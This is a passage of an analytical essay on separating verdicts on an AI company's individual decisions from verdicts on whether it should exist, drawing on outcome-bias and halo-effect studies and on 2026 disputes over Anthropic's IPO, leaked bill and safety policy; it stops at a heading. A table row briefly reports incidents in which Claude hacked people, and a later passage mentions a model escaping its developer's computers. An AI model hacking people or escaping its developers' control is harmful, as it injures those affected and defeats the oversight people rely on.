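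In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The students read the heart case twice, well apart. The operation succeeded in one version and killed the man in the other. The doctor's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. In nearly half of the pairs, a student gave both versions the same rating. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the bias.

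Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also let the outcome affect their judgments.

The bias may arise because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In the second experiment, 41 students rated similar decisions and the importance of various arguments. The bias appeared again, but the outcome clearly changed the weight they gave to the arguments only when a doctor, rather than the patient, had chosen surgery. Attention can therefore explain at most part of the bias.

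In medical cases, students could suspect that the doctor knew something they didn't. The third experiment removed this possibility by using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and at −6.5 when he lost.

They also reacted to results that never affected him. When he took the safe $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300. So if a company holds a model back and a rival releases a similar one without disaster, people are likely to think less of the company's caution, even if the danger was real and the rival was lucky.

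In the fourth experiment, students also predicted how competent the doctor would be in future. Baron and Hershey told them that somebody else performed the surgery and that the doctor knew no more than the students did. Students who did not think outcomes should count still rated the doctor as more competent when the patient did well, by about 3 points out of 100.

The fifth experiment is my favourite kind of evidence, because bias and good judgment pull in opposite directions.

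Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing card decks for them both, and that each would win $20 for a red card. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a mystery deck with unknown proportions of red and black. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which suggested that the mystery deck held plenty more, but sensible after a black one. Yet when the classmate drew red both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate drew black both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

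These were small studies of students at one university. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On average, people rated the decision to operate 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. But most of them thought the outcome should count, so some of the gap may come from what they mean by a good decision. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and they showed the bias too, with average ratings of 1.71 and 0.96.

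The evidence that outcomes affect moral judgments is weaker. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems to people. Outcomes may therefore affect opinions of a company's competence more reliably than opinions of its ethics.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this, and outsiders judging an AI company often lack that knowledge. Suppose half of all releases are careful, with a 1% chance of a serious accident, and half are reckless, with a 10% chance. If a release ends in an accident, the chance that it was reckless rises from 50% to about 91%. If it goes well, the chance falls only to about 48%. A company that points to years without a catastrophe is offering weak evidence of good decisions, because reckless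 companies usually avoid one too. Once an outsider has the company's test results and knows what its leaders expected, the outcome adds little, whether good or bad.

### Why good decisions do not add up to a good company

Counting how many of a company's decisions were good doesn't show whether the company should exist, even if every decision is judged correctly. Each decision is judged against the other things the company could have done, not against a world in which the company doesn't exist.

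A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Imagine the company making default choices, meaning whatever an ordinary company in its position would have done. Then replace the defaults with its actual choices one at a time, and note how the risk changes after each replacement:

**Net effect = (risk with default choices − risk without the company) + change from choice 1 + change from choice 2 + change from choice 3**

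The changes go from the default world to the actual one, so they add up to the risk with the company as it really is minus the risk without it. A positive total means the company raised the risk.

Now suppose the invented company from March also publishes a safety method and backs a bill. Catastrophic risk would be 20% if the company had never existed and 22% if it existed and made the default choices. The delay cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the publication by 0.3 and the bill by 0.6, to 20.6%. All three choices were better than the defaults, but the risk is still 0.6 points higher than if the company had never existed.

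A second invented company has the opposite record. With default choices, its existence lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, perhaps because it draws customers away from a much more reckless rival. But it then rushes out a model, publishes a method that mostly helps people build dangerous systems, and lobbies against a good bill.

| | Company with three good choices | Company with three bad choices |
|---|---|---|
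| Risk without the company | 20% | 20% |
| Risk with default choices | 22% | 19% |
| After its choice about the release | 21.5% | 19.2% |
| After its choice about publishing | 21.2% | 19.3% |
| After its choice about the bill | 20.6% | 19.7% |
| Net effect | 0.6 points higher | 0.3 points lower |

Someone who judged the two companies only by their conduct would keep the first and close the second. Both choices would be wrong if the aim was a lower risk than in a world without the companies. Good decisions can outweigh the risk added by starting a company, but the first company's decisions would have had to lower the risk by more than 2 points, and counting its good decisions doesn't show whether they did.

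Real verdicts are even harder to add up, because each one depends on what the company knew at the time, while the net effect depends on how its choices actually changed the risk. A release that was sensible in March can turn out to have raised the risk once people learn more about the model. The invented figures avoid this problem because they are based on the assumption that the company's estimates were right.

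### The order of the choices and the choice of default

The sum also implies that each choice has a fixed value, which may not be true. Suppose the bill requires developers to test their models for several weeks before release. The company's voluntary delay adds less protection if the bill comes first, because the company then has to do most of that testing anyway. The bill likewise adds less if the company has already delayed its model, because some of the protection is already in place.

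| Counted first | Worth of the delay | Worth of the bill | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delay | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| The bill | 0.2 points | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |

The total is the same in both orders, but the delay is worth more than twice as much in one as in the other. Someone who favors voluntary restraint and someone who favors regulation could each choose the order that supports their view without getting any fact wrong.

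Choices can also depend on each other in the opposite way, with each worth little without the other. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines a government that vaccinates 30% of a population and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35%. Without the vaccines, the reminders would achieve nothing. The charity seems to deserve all the credit for the extra 5 percentage points if the government acts first, but the government seems to deserve it if the reminders are already going out when the vaccines arrive.

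Sempere's solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could be added. It gives the charity 2.5 points and the government 32.5. For the invented company, it gives the delay 0.35 points, halfway between 0.5 and 0.2, and the bill 0.75. These add up to 1.1, the value of the two together.

Economists use the same rule when several causes interact. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order of the causes makes no difference if their effects simply add together. If part of the result appears only when two causes are both present, the average splits that part equally between them.

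Averaging is a fair way to divide credit but a poor guide for someone about to act. If the bill is already law, a chief executive considering a delay should expect it to remove 0.2 points of risk, not the average of 0.35, which includes an order of events that can no longer happen.

Averaging also doesn't settle what the default should be. Audoly and colleagues point out that their method divides up only the difference from a reference value, the result when none of the causes is present. For an AI company, the reference value is the result of the default choices, and people can reasonably disagree about what those are. One person may think an ordinary company would have released the March model on schedule, while another may think any company would have delayed it after such an alarming test.

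If the default includes the delay, the risk with default choices is 21.5% instead of 22%. The company's existence then adds 1.5 points and its remaining choices remove 0.9, which still leaves the risk 0.6 points higher than without the company. The choice of default changes how much of the net effect is attributed to the company's existence and how much to its choices, but not the total. That choice is only partly arbitrary, because a default should be something a company in that position might really have done. If the default were to give all its money to charity, almost anything the company did would look terrible by comparison.

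### Verdicts that both sides can share

People who disagree about whether a company should exist can often agree about what it did, because the risk without the company appears only in the existence part of the sum. Suppose a critic thinks the risk would have been 18% without the invented company, and so concludes that the company raised it by 2.6 points, while an admirer thinks it would have been 25%, and concludes that the company lowered it by 4.4 points. They can still agree that the delay reduced the risk from 22% to 21.5%.

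A verdict on a decision is view-independent if it stays the same whether one thinks the company's existence is good or bad. The verdict on the delay is view-independent in this example because the two people disagree only about what the world would be like without the company. In real disputes, people usually also disagree about whether it is good for the company to be strong, and most decisions make a company at least slightly stronger or weaker.

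Suppose the six-week delay loses some customers to a rival. The admirer thinks the rival is less careful, which adds 0.1 points of risk. The critic thinks a weaker company slows the race, which removes another 0.1 points. The admirer then estimates that the delay cuts the risk by 0.4 points and the critic estimates 0.6, so both still approve of it. But if the extra training had removed only 0.05 points, the admirer would think the delay raised the risk by 0.05 points, while the critic would think it cut the risk by 0.15. A verdict is view-independent when the effects both sides accept are larger than the effects they dispute.

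Growth decisions, which make the company larger or faster, rarely pass this test. Raising money or buying computing power affects risk mostly by making the company stronger, and the two sides disagree about whether that is good or bad.

Anthropic's stock market launch and a private sale of shares, for example, together brought in about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. It sold 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, so the $5 above the top of that range was worth about $5.6 billion. Someone who believes in the race to the top can welcome that extra money for safety research and for staying at the frontier,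 while someone who thinks Anthropic makes the race worse will object that it adds more money to the race.

More facts about the sale wouldn't necessarily make the two sides agree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that, before the launch, Anthropic warned of safety risks, huge computing costs and fierce competition. Both sides can believe the whole warning and still disagree about whether a richer Anthropic would reduce those safety risks.

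A person's view of whether a company should exist can differ from their view of whether it should grow, though people often base the second on the first. Someone who regrets that Anthropic exists may still want it to grow now, because they think a less careful company would lead otherwise. It's also possible to be glad that Anthropic exists and think it was more useful when it was smaller.

People who disagree about whether a company should grow may find it easier to agree on the terms of its growth. If two investors offer the same sum and only one demands a say over release dates, a critic and an admirer of the company may both prefer the investor who doesn't, since the company gets the same amount of money either way.

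Computing power raises a similar issue on a larger scale. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported the size of the company's commitment, and *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quoted a description of its investments as ones "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". If Anthropic has to pay most of the bill even when it slows down, a pause becomes much more expensive, so people who value the company because it might one day stop also have a reason to dislike the contracts. Admirers and critics will disagree about whether Anthropic should have that much computing power, but both could prefer contracts that let it cancel part of its order, provided that the right to cancel did not cost too much.

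## What goes wrong when the two verdicts are merged

People who merge the two verdicts tend to make one of five mistakes. They let their opinion of the company decide their opinion of an act. They treat every act as proof of what they already thought. They change the baseline partway through an argument. They show that a company is better than its rivals and conclude that it is good enough. Or they answer a specific complaint by listing the company's good deeds. Both admirers and critics of Anthropic make these mistakes.

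### Opinions that spread

Suppose two companies adopt the same rule requiring their models to refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous. Someone who trusts only one of the companies may call its rule responsible and the other's a publicity stunt.

Psychologists call this the halo effect, meaning that a general impression changes how people see the details. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may really have been less pleasant when he was being cold, but his accent was the same in both films.

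The students didn't notice what had happened. Those who saw the cold film said that disliking the man had not affected how they rated his accent and looks. They thought his accent and looks had made them like him less. So asking people whether they are being fair is a poor check. A critic of Anthropic may sincerely believe that a contract's terms lowered her opinion of the company, when she actually judged the terms harshly because she already thought poorly of the company.

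One study of one instructor is weak evidence, but researchers have found a related effect many times. In *Examining the "Attractiveness Halo Effect" Across Cultures* (2022), Carlota Batres and Victor Shiramizu used face ratings given by more than 11,000 people in 45 countries. The raters tended to judge attractive strangers to have better characters.

People also do this with groups and companies. Barry Staw, in *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975), had small groups of students predict a company's sales and earnings, then told each group at random that it had done well or badly. Students who thought their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating. Alexander Chernev and Sean Blair, in *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2015), found that people thought a company's products worked better when they knew it gave to charity, even when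 they could try the products themselves and the charity had nothing to do with them. The effect was weaker when people thought the company gave out of self-interest.

These experiments apply only partly to AI companies. The participants knew very little and had no reason to care, whereas someone who has followed Anthropic for five years knows a great deal and may care very much. It isn't clear that caring improves judgment, though. Outsiders also usually can't see what they most need to judge, such as how thoroughly a company tested a model, so they rely on their general impression of the company instead.

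People are sometimes right to let their view of a company affect how they judge its decisions. If a company has kept its last ten promises, it is sensible to expect it to keep the next one. Reputation helps predict what a company will do and guess at what it hides, but it is a bad guide to anything you can read for yourself, like the text of a rule.

The people inside a company can make the same mistake about themselves. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders do. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he argued that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the American government. An employee who thinks "we are the careful ones" may approve a huge purchase of computers without asking whether that purchase is careful.

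### Acts that can only count one way

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit its own business. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he thought the company was using such rules to force "woke AI" on the public. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

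A year later *The MisAnthropic Statement* also accused Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, although many of its signatories want far stricter rules than Sacks does. Critics can easily find a selfish motive for any position a company takes on a bill. A strict bill burdens smaller competitors, a weak one leaves the company free to do as it likes, and silence avoids making enemies.

Some critics treat Anthropic's safety policy similarly. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, dismisses the company's talk of safety as lip service. In *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"), she describes it as arguably the worst of the AI companies. When Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf concluded that it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it no longer found useful for marketing. AI Now Institute's *AI Company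 Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector* also quotes her calling the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

A critic could be right that Anthropic's strong safety policy is marketing, and another could be right that weakening the policy proves it was marketing. But if someone believes both, nothing Anthropic does with the policy could change their mind. Admirers do the same thing when they take a strict policy as proof that the company is principled and a looser one as proof that it is realistic.

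Before a company acts, it helps to estimate how likely each choice would be if your view of the company were wrong. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that a company is cynical. She thinks a sincere company would back a strict bill nine times in ten, and a cynical one six times in ten, because backing it is good publicity. If the company backs the bill, her confidence that it is cynical should fall to about 73%. If it opposes the bill, her confidence should rise to about 94%. Support for the bill is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and she can't reasonably count it as further proof of cynicism.

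One act can also be evidence about the whole company when the case for the company depends on acts of that kind. In October 2026 a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers leaked, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, said it made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". He pointed out that Anthropic has long justified being at the frontier partly by the influence this gives it in Washington, which it can use to argue for adequate laws. If it uses that influence to argue for weak ones, that part of the justification fails. This argument is better than the claim that the bill reveals what Anthropic's leaders are really like, but it still rests on one draft, which the company promised to revise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

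### A baseline that moves

A critic could complain that if Anthropic hadn't built Mythos, the model it held back because of its hacking ability, there would have been nothing to hold back. The same critic could also complain that Anthropic should have given Mythos to more hospitals so that they could repair their software. Both complaints may be right, but they can't both describe the harm Anthropic did compared with the same alternative, because hospitals couldn't have used Mythos if Anthropic hadn't built it.

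Defenders change the baseline too. They may defend a purchase of computing power by comparing the world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist and somebody less careful leads the field, but defend a delayed release by comparing it with Anthropic selling the model at once. In both cases they have picked the comparison that makes the company look best. If they compared the purchase with Anthropic's other options, as they did with the release, they would have to ask what Anthropic could have done with fewer computers.

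George Newman and Daylian Cain found a similar shift in how people judge strangers. In four experiments reported in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), people often judged a good deed with a selfish motive more harshly than plain selfishness. In one experiment, a man volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. They rated the man as less moral when he volunteered at the shelter, although he did some good there. A third group read both stories and did not rate the shelter volunteer lower than the coffee shop volunteer.

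Newman and Cain attribute this to the different alternatives the two men bring to mind. When people read about the shelter, they imagine someone who helps the homeless and wants nothing in return, and the man looks bad by comparison. When they read about the coffee shop, they don't think of charity at all. Participants reacted similarly to companies. They disapproved when the clothing company Gap profited from a line of products that raised money for charity, but were less harsh after a reminder that Gap could have given nothing.

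If people judge AI companies this way, a developer that gets good publicity for delaying a risky model may look worse than one that never considered delaying. People will compare the first developer with an imaginary company that delayed purely out of concern, but won't compare the second with anything.

It's hard to know how strong this effect is outside the laboratory. Participants rated morality from a few sentences about a stranger, and four experiments in one paper are limited evidence about a whole industry. The effect also disappeared when participants saw the two cases together, so specialists who constantly compare Anthropic with OpenAI should be less prone to it than people who read about one company at a time, as most news readers do. Nor does the effect justify dismissing complaints that come with reasons. If a critic says that a delay was too short to fix the model, neither the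 company's motives nor the critic's psychology affects whether that is true.

### Better than the others

In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, the forum writer Brangus says he thinks well-informed people often excuse Anthropic because they compare it with its competitors. He grants that OpenAI and xAI are "more insane and irresponsible" than Anthropic, and is unsure about Google DeepMind. He discusses this under the heading "Anchoring", the psychologists' term for staying too close to the figure or example you started with. Someone who starts with the most reckless company will find the next one reassuring.

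Suppose one company's plans carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and another's carry 5%. The second company is half as risky, but no government would let an airline operate with a risk close to 5%.

Comparing a company with its rivals is still right for some purposes. A hospital that is going to buy an AI model should want the safest seller. An engineer choosing between job offers from two frontier developers should want to know which is more careful. But a legislator deciding how much risk any company may take needs a limit that doesn't depend on how bad the worst company is.

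CA23 (2026), in the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, keeps these judgments apart unusually well. The writer thinks Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved in ordinary use than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but also that its strategy is deeply flawed. The post describes Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing and spending its lead over rivals on alignment research. The writer expects that lead to be less than a month, which is very little time for research the whole plan depends on, and having better-behaved models than OpenAI doesn't lengthen the lead.

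A company can also be better than its rivals in one way and worse in another. One forum commenter thought Anthropic was somewhat more concerned with safety than the other frontier developers but did more damage than OpenAI, because it was so good at getting people who fear AI to help develop it, keep quiet and accept the money. Somebody who asks only whether Anthropic is "better" will miss this difference.

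Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake of concluding that a company with unacceptable practices is no better than any other. If enough customers and officials thought that way, companies would gain nothing by being more careful than their competitors.

### Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's nine answers

Several of these mistakes appeared in one public argument in October 2026. On October 19, Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's chief strategy officer, wrote that Anthropic's response to the anger over its leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin's core question was what Anthropic even is, and he supported it with a list of nine things the company had recently done or said.

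Dario Amodei replied at length on X two days later, and Constantin reported that more than 800,000 people had soon viewed the post. Amodei thanked Calvin, said he was a fan of his investigations, and thought something would be wrong if a company as large as Anthropic didn't get harsh criticism almost every day. But he disagreed with the thrust of the list, writing that a good fraction of the complaints concerned consequences of the race to the top, which had been Anthropic's strategy for years.

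The table gives Calvin's complaints and Amodei's answers, as Mowshowitz summarised them. The last column gives a judgment about whether a person would need to decide if Anthropic should exist, or at least if it should be strong, before reaching a verdict.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer | Does the verdict depend on the existence question? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own team designing chips | Ordinary business | Yes, a growth decision |
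| It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business | Yes, a growth decision |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Mostly, as a growth decision |
| It spends heavily on computing power to speed up its own AI research | Ordinary business | Yes, a growth decision |
| Its new Responsible Scaling Policy drops the promise to slow or stop by itself when it can't show that risks are under control | Needed for flexibility | Partly |
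| It added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally | Needed for flexibility | Mostly not |
| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked this back | Could have handled it better | No |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House's SI (superintelligence) Accords | Could have handled it better | Yes |
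| It circulated a draft bill that would override much state law and make it hard for the government to block a model | Could have handled it better | Mostly not |

Four of the complaints are about growth decisions, which admirers and critics of the race to the top will judge differently. Amodei was right that these decisions follow from the strategy, but that answer can only satisfy people who already accept the strategy. Calvin's question was partly about whether people should accept it.

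Even the growth decisions raise narrower questions, such as how carefully a person checks the work when Claude leads a piece of AI development. An admirer and a critic of Anthropic could both want more checking and both look at how many of Claude's mistakes the staff catch.

Amodei also said that the first four items came before the call to pace the frontier. That is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, because a company can sign a contract in good faith and change its mind later. The reply is less convincing as a defense of Anthropic's continued spending on faster research, which the company can reconsider every month. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before.

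The remark about second place states the argument for Anthropic's existence in seven words, though it looks at first like a minor public relations slip. Someone who believes in the race to the top should think it broadly true and perhaps badly timed, while someone who fears the race will hear an excuse that any company could use. Better handling would have changed the tone but not resolved that disagreement.

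The letter to Congress, by contrast, can be checked without deciding whether the founders should have started the company. Its accuracy depends on why Claude hacked people and what Anthropic knew when it wrote the letter. The draft bill can largely be judged separately too, since Anthropic's supporters and critics can both ask whether it would let the government stop a dangerous model in time. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the aim was a power that the government could use but that courts would guard against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the company appeared to be putting its business interests first. They disagreed about the legal standard, which a lawyer could examine without having an opinion on the AI race.

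The two complaints about safety rules are harder to sort. Whether Anthropic should promise to stop alone depends on whether stopping alone would make the world safer, which is close to the question of whether the company should exist. Whether it should drop a promise that people had relied on is a separate question. An admirer could think the new policy wiser and still object to how the company abandoned the old one. Rules about internal use can be judged more directly, because a model that escapes from a company's own computers is dangerous whatever you think of the company. But a very strict rule would slow the company down, so judging it also involves the old argument about growth.

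Amodei then gave a list of his own. These were decisions from the past year that he said had strong safety benefits and cost Anthropic commercially:

- helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular;
- putting very strong safeguards on biological questions;
- holding back its Mythos-class models from February until June;
- publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
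- its clash with the Department of War;
- supporting export controls;
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control;
- publishing extensive reports on its models and their risks;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He thought this list far outweighed Calvin's, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Congress at all. The letter would be just as inaccurate even if all nine decisions had been excellent.

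But Calvin had also asked what kind of company Anthropic is, and its good deeds are relevant to that question. If he cites nine acts as evidence of its character, Amodei may cite nine others. Because Calvin used particular complaints to support a question about the whole company, the two men could easily end up addressing different questions. Amodei could answer the broad one and give some of the particular complaints only a sentence or two.

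His list has some weaknesses even as an answer to the broad question. He chose decisions that were expensive, but expense is better evidence of sincerity than of good results. A company could give up a billion dollars of sales without making anybody safer, or fix a dangerous setting for nothing. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had cost Anthropic a lot and didn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he thought other legitimate considerations had forced the decision in several cases. If so, the company had fewer real alternatives than the list implies and deserves less credit for choosing well.

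People could also disagree about some of the nine in the same way as they do about the computing deals. Export controls slow down Chinese developers, so someone who wants America to stay ahead would welcome them more than someone like Zarkesh, the former employee who complained that Anthropic's hostility to China had held back cooperation.

Amodei agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes and took responsibility for them, though as Mowshowitz read him, he also thought that a company acting under pressure should expect to make a few. That is reasonable up to a point, since a company that never made a mistake would probably be far too slow. But the three mistakes he conceded all favored Anthropic's interests. The letter played down a dangerous incident, the remark defended racing, and the bill would have limited the government's power over companies like Anthropic. Honest mistakes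 should sometimes go against a company's interests. Perhaps some did, but Calvin was collecting complaints and had no reason to list them.

The following month, Amodei (2026) described the broader question more carefully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalled wondering, long before Anthropic existed, whether he should work on AI at all. He came to believe that the danger depends on what developers and governments do, unlike the fixed odds on a throw of dice, so he thought people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He is surely right that safeguards, testing and careful training change the risk. But a developer can do all of this well and still leave a risk too large to take, so a good answer about how to build AI doesn't settle whether to build it.

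### A verdict on the whole company

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the AI it warns about. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

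The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which accompanied the statement, said the signatories were challenging the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) listed the organisers' three main charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

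All three charges concern conduct, and people can check each of them against documents. The conclusion is harder to check because "not a safe AI company" could mean that the company's label is misleading, that its practices are too dangerous to accept, or that the world would be safer without it. The charges support the first meaning quite well, but they support the second only when combined with a standard for what is acceptable. They give little support to the third, because a company can mislead investors and break promises while still holding back a worse competitor.

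The signatories probably couldn't agree on the third meaning anyway. Holly Elmore and other campaigners who signed want to pause AI, but Guillaume Verdon wants it to go faster, so he can't object that Anthropic speeds it up. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition disagree on almost everything but all see the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That worry about power and self-deception is close to Thompson's.

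Judging the whole company from a few acts has a good defence. The organisers introduce their statement by saying that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its business and political aims. On this view, Anthropic invited an overall judgment by advertising an overall quality. If a bakery sells its bread as free of nuts, one loaf with nuts in it makes the label false, even if most of the loaves were fine. Anthropic's shares were about to go on sale, and some buyers were presumably choosing the company because they believed its safety claims.

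The defence works best for exact promises. A commitment to pause under stated conditions is a bit like the nut-free label, since a company either keeps it or doesn't. "Safe" is a matter of degree, and the wording changes slightly between the introduction and the verdict. An "AI safety company" might be one that works on making AI safe, even if that work is dangerous, as bomb disposal is, whereas a "safe AI company" sounds like one that isn't dangerous. Anthropic describes itself as dedicated to building systems that are steerable, interpretable and safe, so it is mostly fair to hold it to the word "safe". But it could fall short of its advertising and still be no worse than companies that advertise less.

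A reader could easily take it that way, because the statement names only Anthropic. Similarly, Newman and Cain's participants judged the man at the shelter harshly because his good deed prompted a comparison that nobody made for the man at the coffee shop.

But people have a sensible reason to be harder on those who claim to be good. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that we dislike hypocrites because, when they condemn a wrong, they falsely suggest that they don't commit it. In their experiments, people did not think badly of someone who condemned a wrong but admitted to doing it too. Admitting to an unrelated wrong didn't help.

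By that standard Anthropic is a mixed case. It has said openly for years that it considers the technology it builds dangerous, so anyone who reads its reasons isn't deceived about the race. It has less excuse if, as the signatories say, it quietly weakened its promises. Amodei's apology for clumsy communication in October doesn't help with either charge, because the signatories were complaining about something else.

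A clearer statement could have kept the charges and said which judgment they supported. For example, "Anthropic should stop advertising itself as a safety company until it restores its commitment to pause" follows from the evidence, and somebody who is glad that Anthropic exists could sign it. To argue that the world would be better off without the company, the organisers would have needed a second statement with different evidence. Each statement might have drawn fewer signatures than the combined one.

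### How Norway's fund separates products from conduct

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has had to make judgments like these for two decades. It invests the country's oil money, is worth roughly $2 trillion, and owns shares in thousands of companies. Its ethical rules include two separate reasons for refusing to own shares in a company.

The fund's first reason for excluding a company is what it makes. The fund excludes companies that produce tobacco, recreational cannabis or certain weapons, including nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. It can also exclude companies that depend heavily on thermal coal, such as those that get 30% or more of their income from it. A cigarette maker can't reverse its exclusion by treating its workers well or telling the truth to regulators, because the fund objects to the cigarettes themselves.

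The fund can also exclude a company for its behavior, if there is an unacceptable risk that the company contributes to things like serious human rights abuses, severe environmental damage or gross corruption. An independent Council on Ethics investigates and recommends what to do, and the central bank decides. The central bank can also put the company under observation or use the fund's votes as a shareholder to press for changes. The rules concern future risk, so a company can return once the risk has fallen. The fund excluded Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers, not its retail business, and readmitted it in 2019, when it was still a retailer.

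The two kinds of exclusion only roughly resemble the two verdicts. The fund excludes a cigarette maker because it doesn't want to profit from the product, without estimating what smokers would have done if that company had never existed. An exclusion for conduct also usually covers a pattern of behaviour, whereas a decision verdict covers a single choice.

Still, anyone using the Norwegian system has to say what they object to. The rules have no category for frontier AI, so a critic who thinks nobody should build it would have to ask for a new product rule, which would cover OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent company as well as Anthropic. Since a company like Google earns most of its money from advertising, the critic would also have to say how much frontier AI is too much, as the coal rule does for coal. A critic who objects to a misleading letter to Congress or a broken promise would have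 to use the rules on conduct and show that the behaviour was serious and likely to continue. Anthropic could answer that objection by behaving differently, whereas a product rule would require it to stop making frontier AI.

In 2025 critics wanted the fund to sell companies whose products or services helped Israel in Gaza and the West Bank. The government feared that the rules on conduct might force the fund to sell technology companies as large as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions, leaving earlier ones in force, while a commission reviewed the rules, with a report due in October 2026. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, argued that a fund without the biggest technology companies would no longer be a broad investment in the world's stock markets. That is a reason to own the shares whether or not the companies have behaved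 badly.

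## Delaying a release: the Mythos models and other cases

Amodei's list of costly decisions included holding back the Mythos-class models. Outsiders have tested these models, and a Chinese company has since released a model with similar abilities, so there is more evidence about this delay than about most decisions by AI companies.

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, according to Amodei's account in Constantin. Its staff and some partners used Claude Mythos Preview for a few weeks before April 7, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Through the project, it gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The April decision is the most useful of these to judge, because by then Anthropic knew what the model could do and had to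 choose who would get it.

### What Anthropic knew in April

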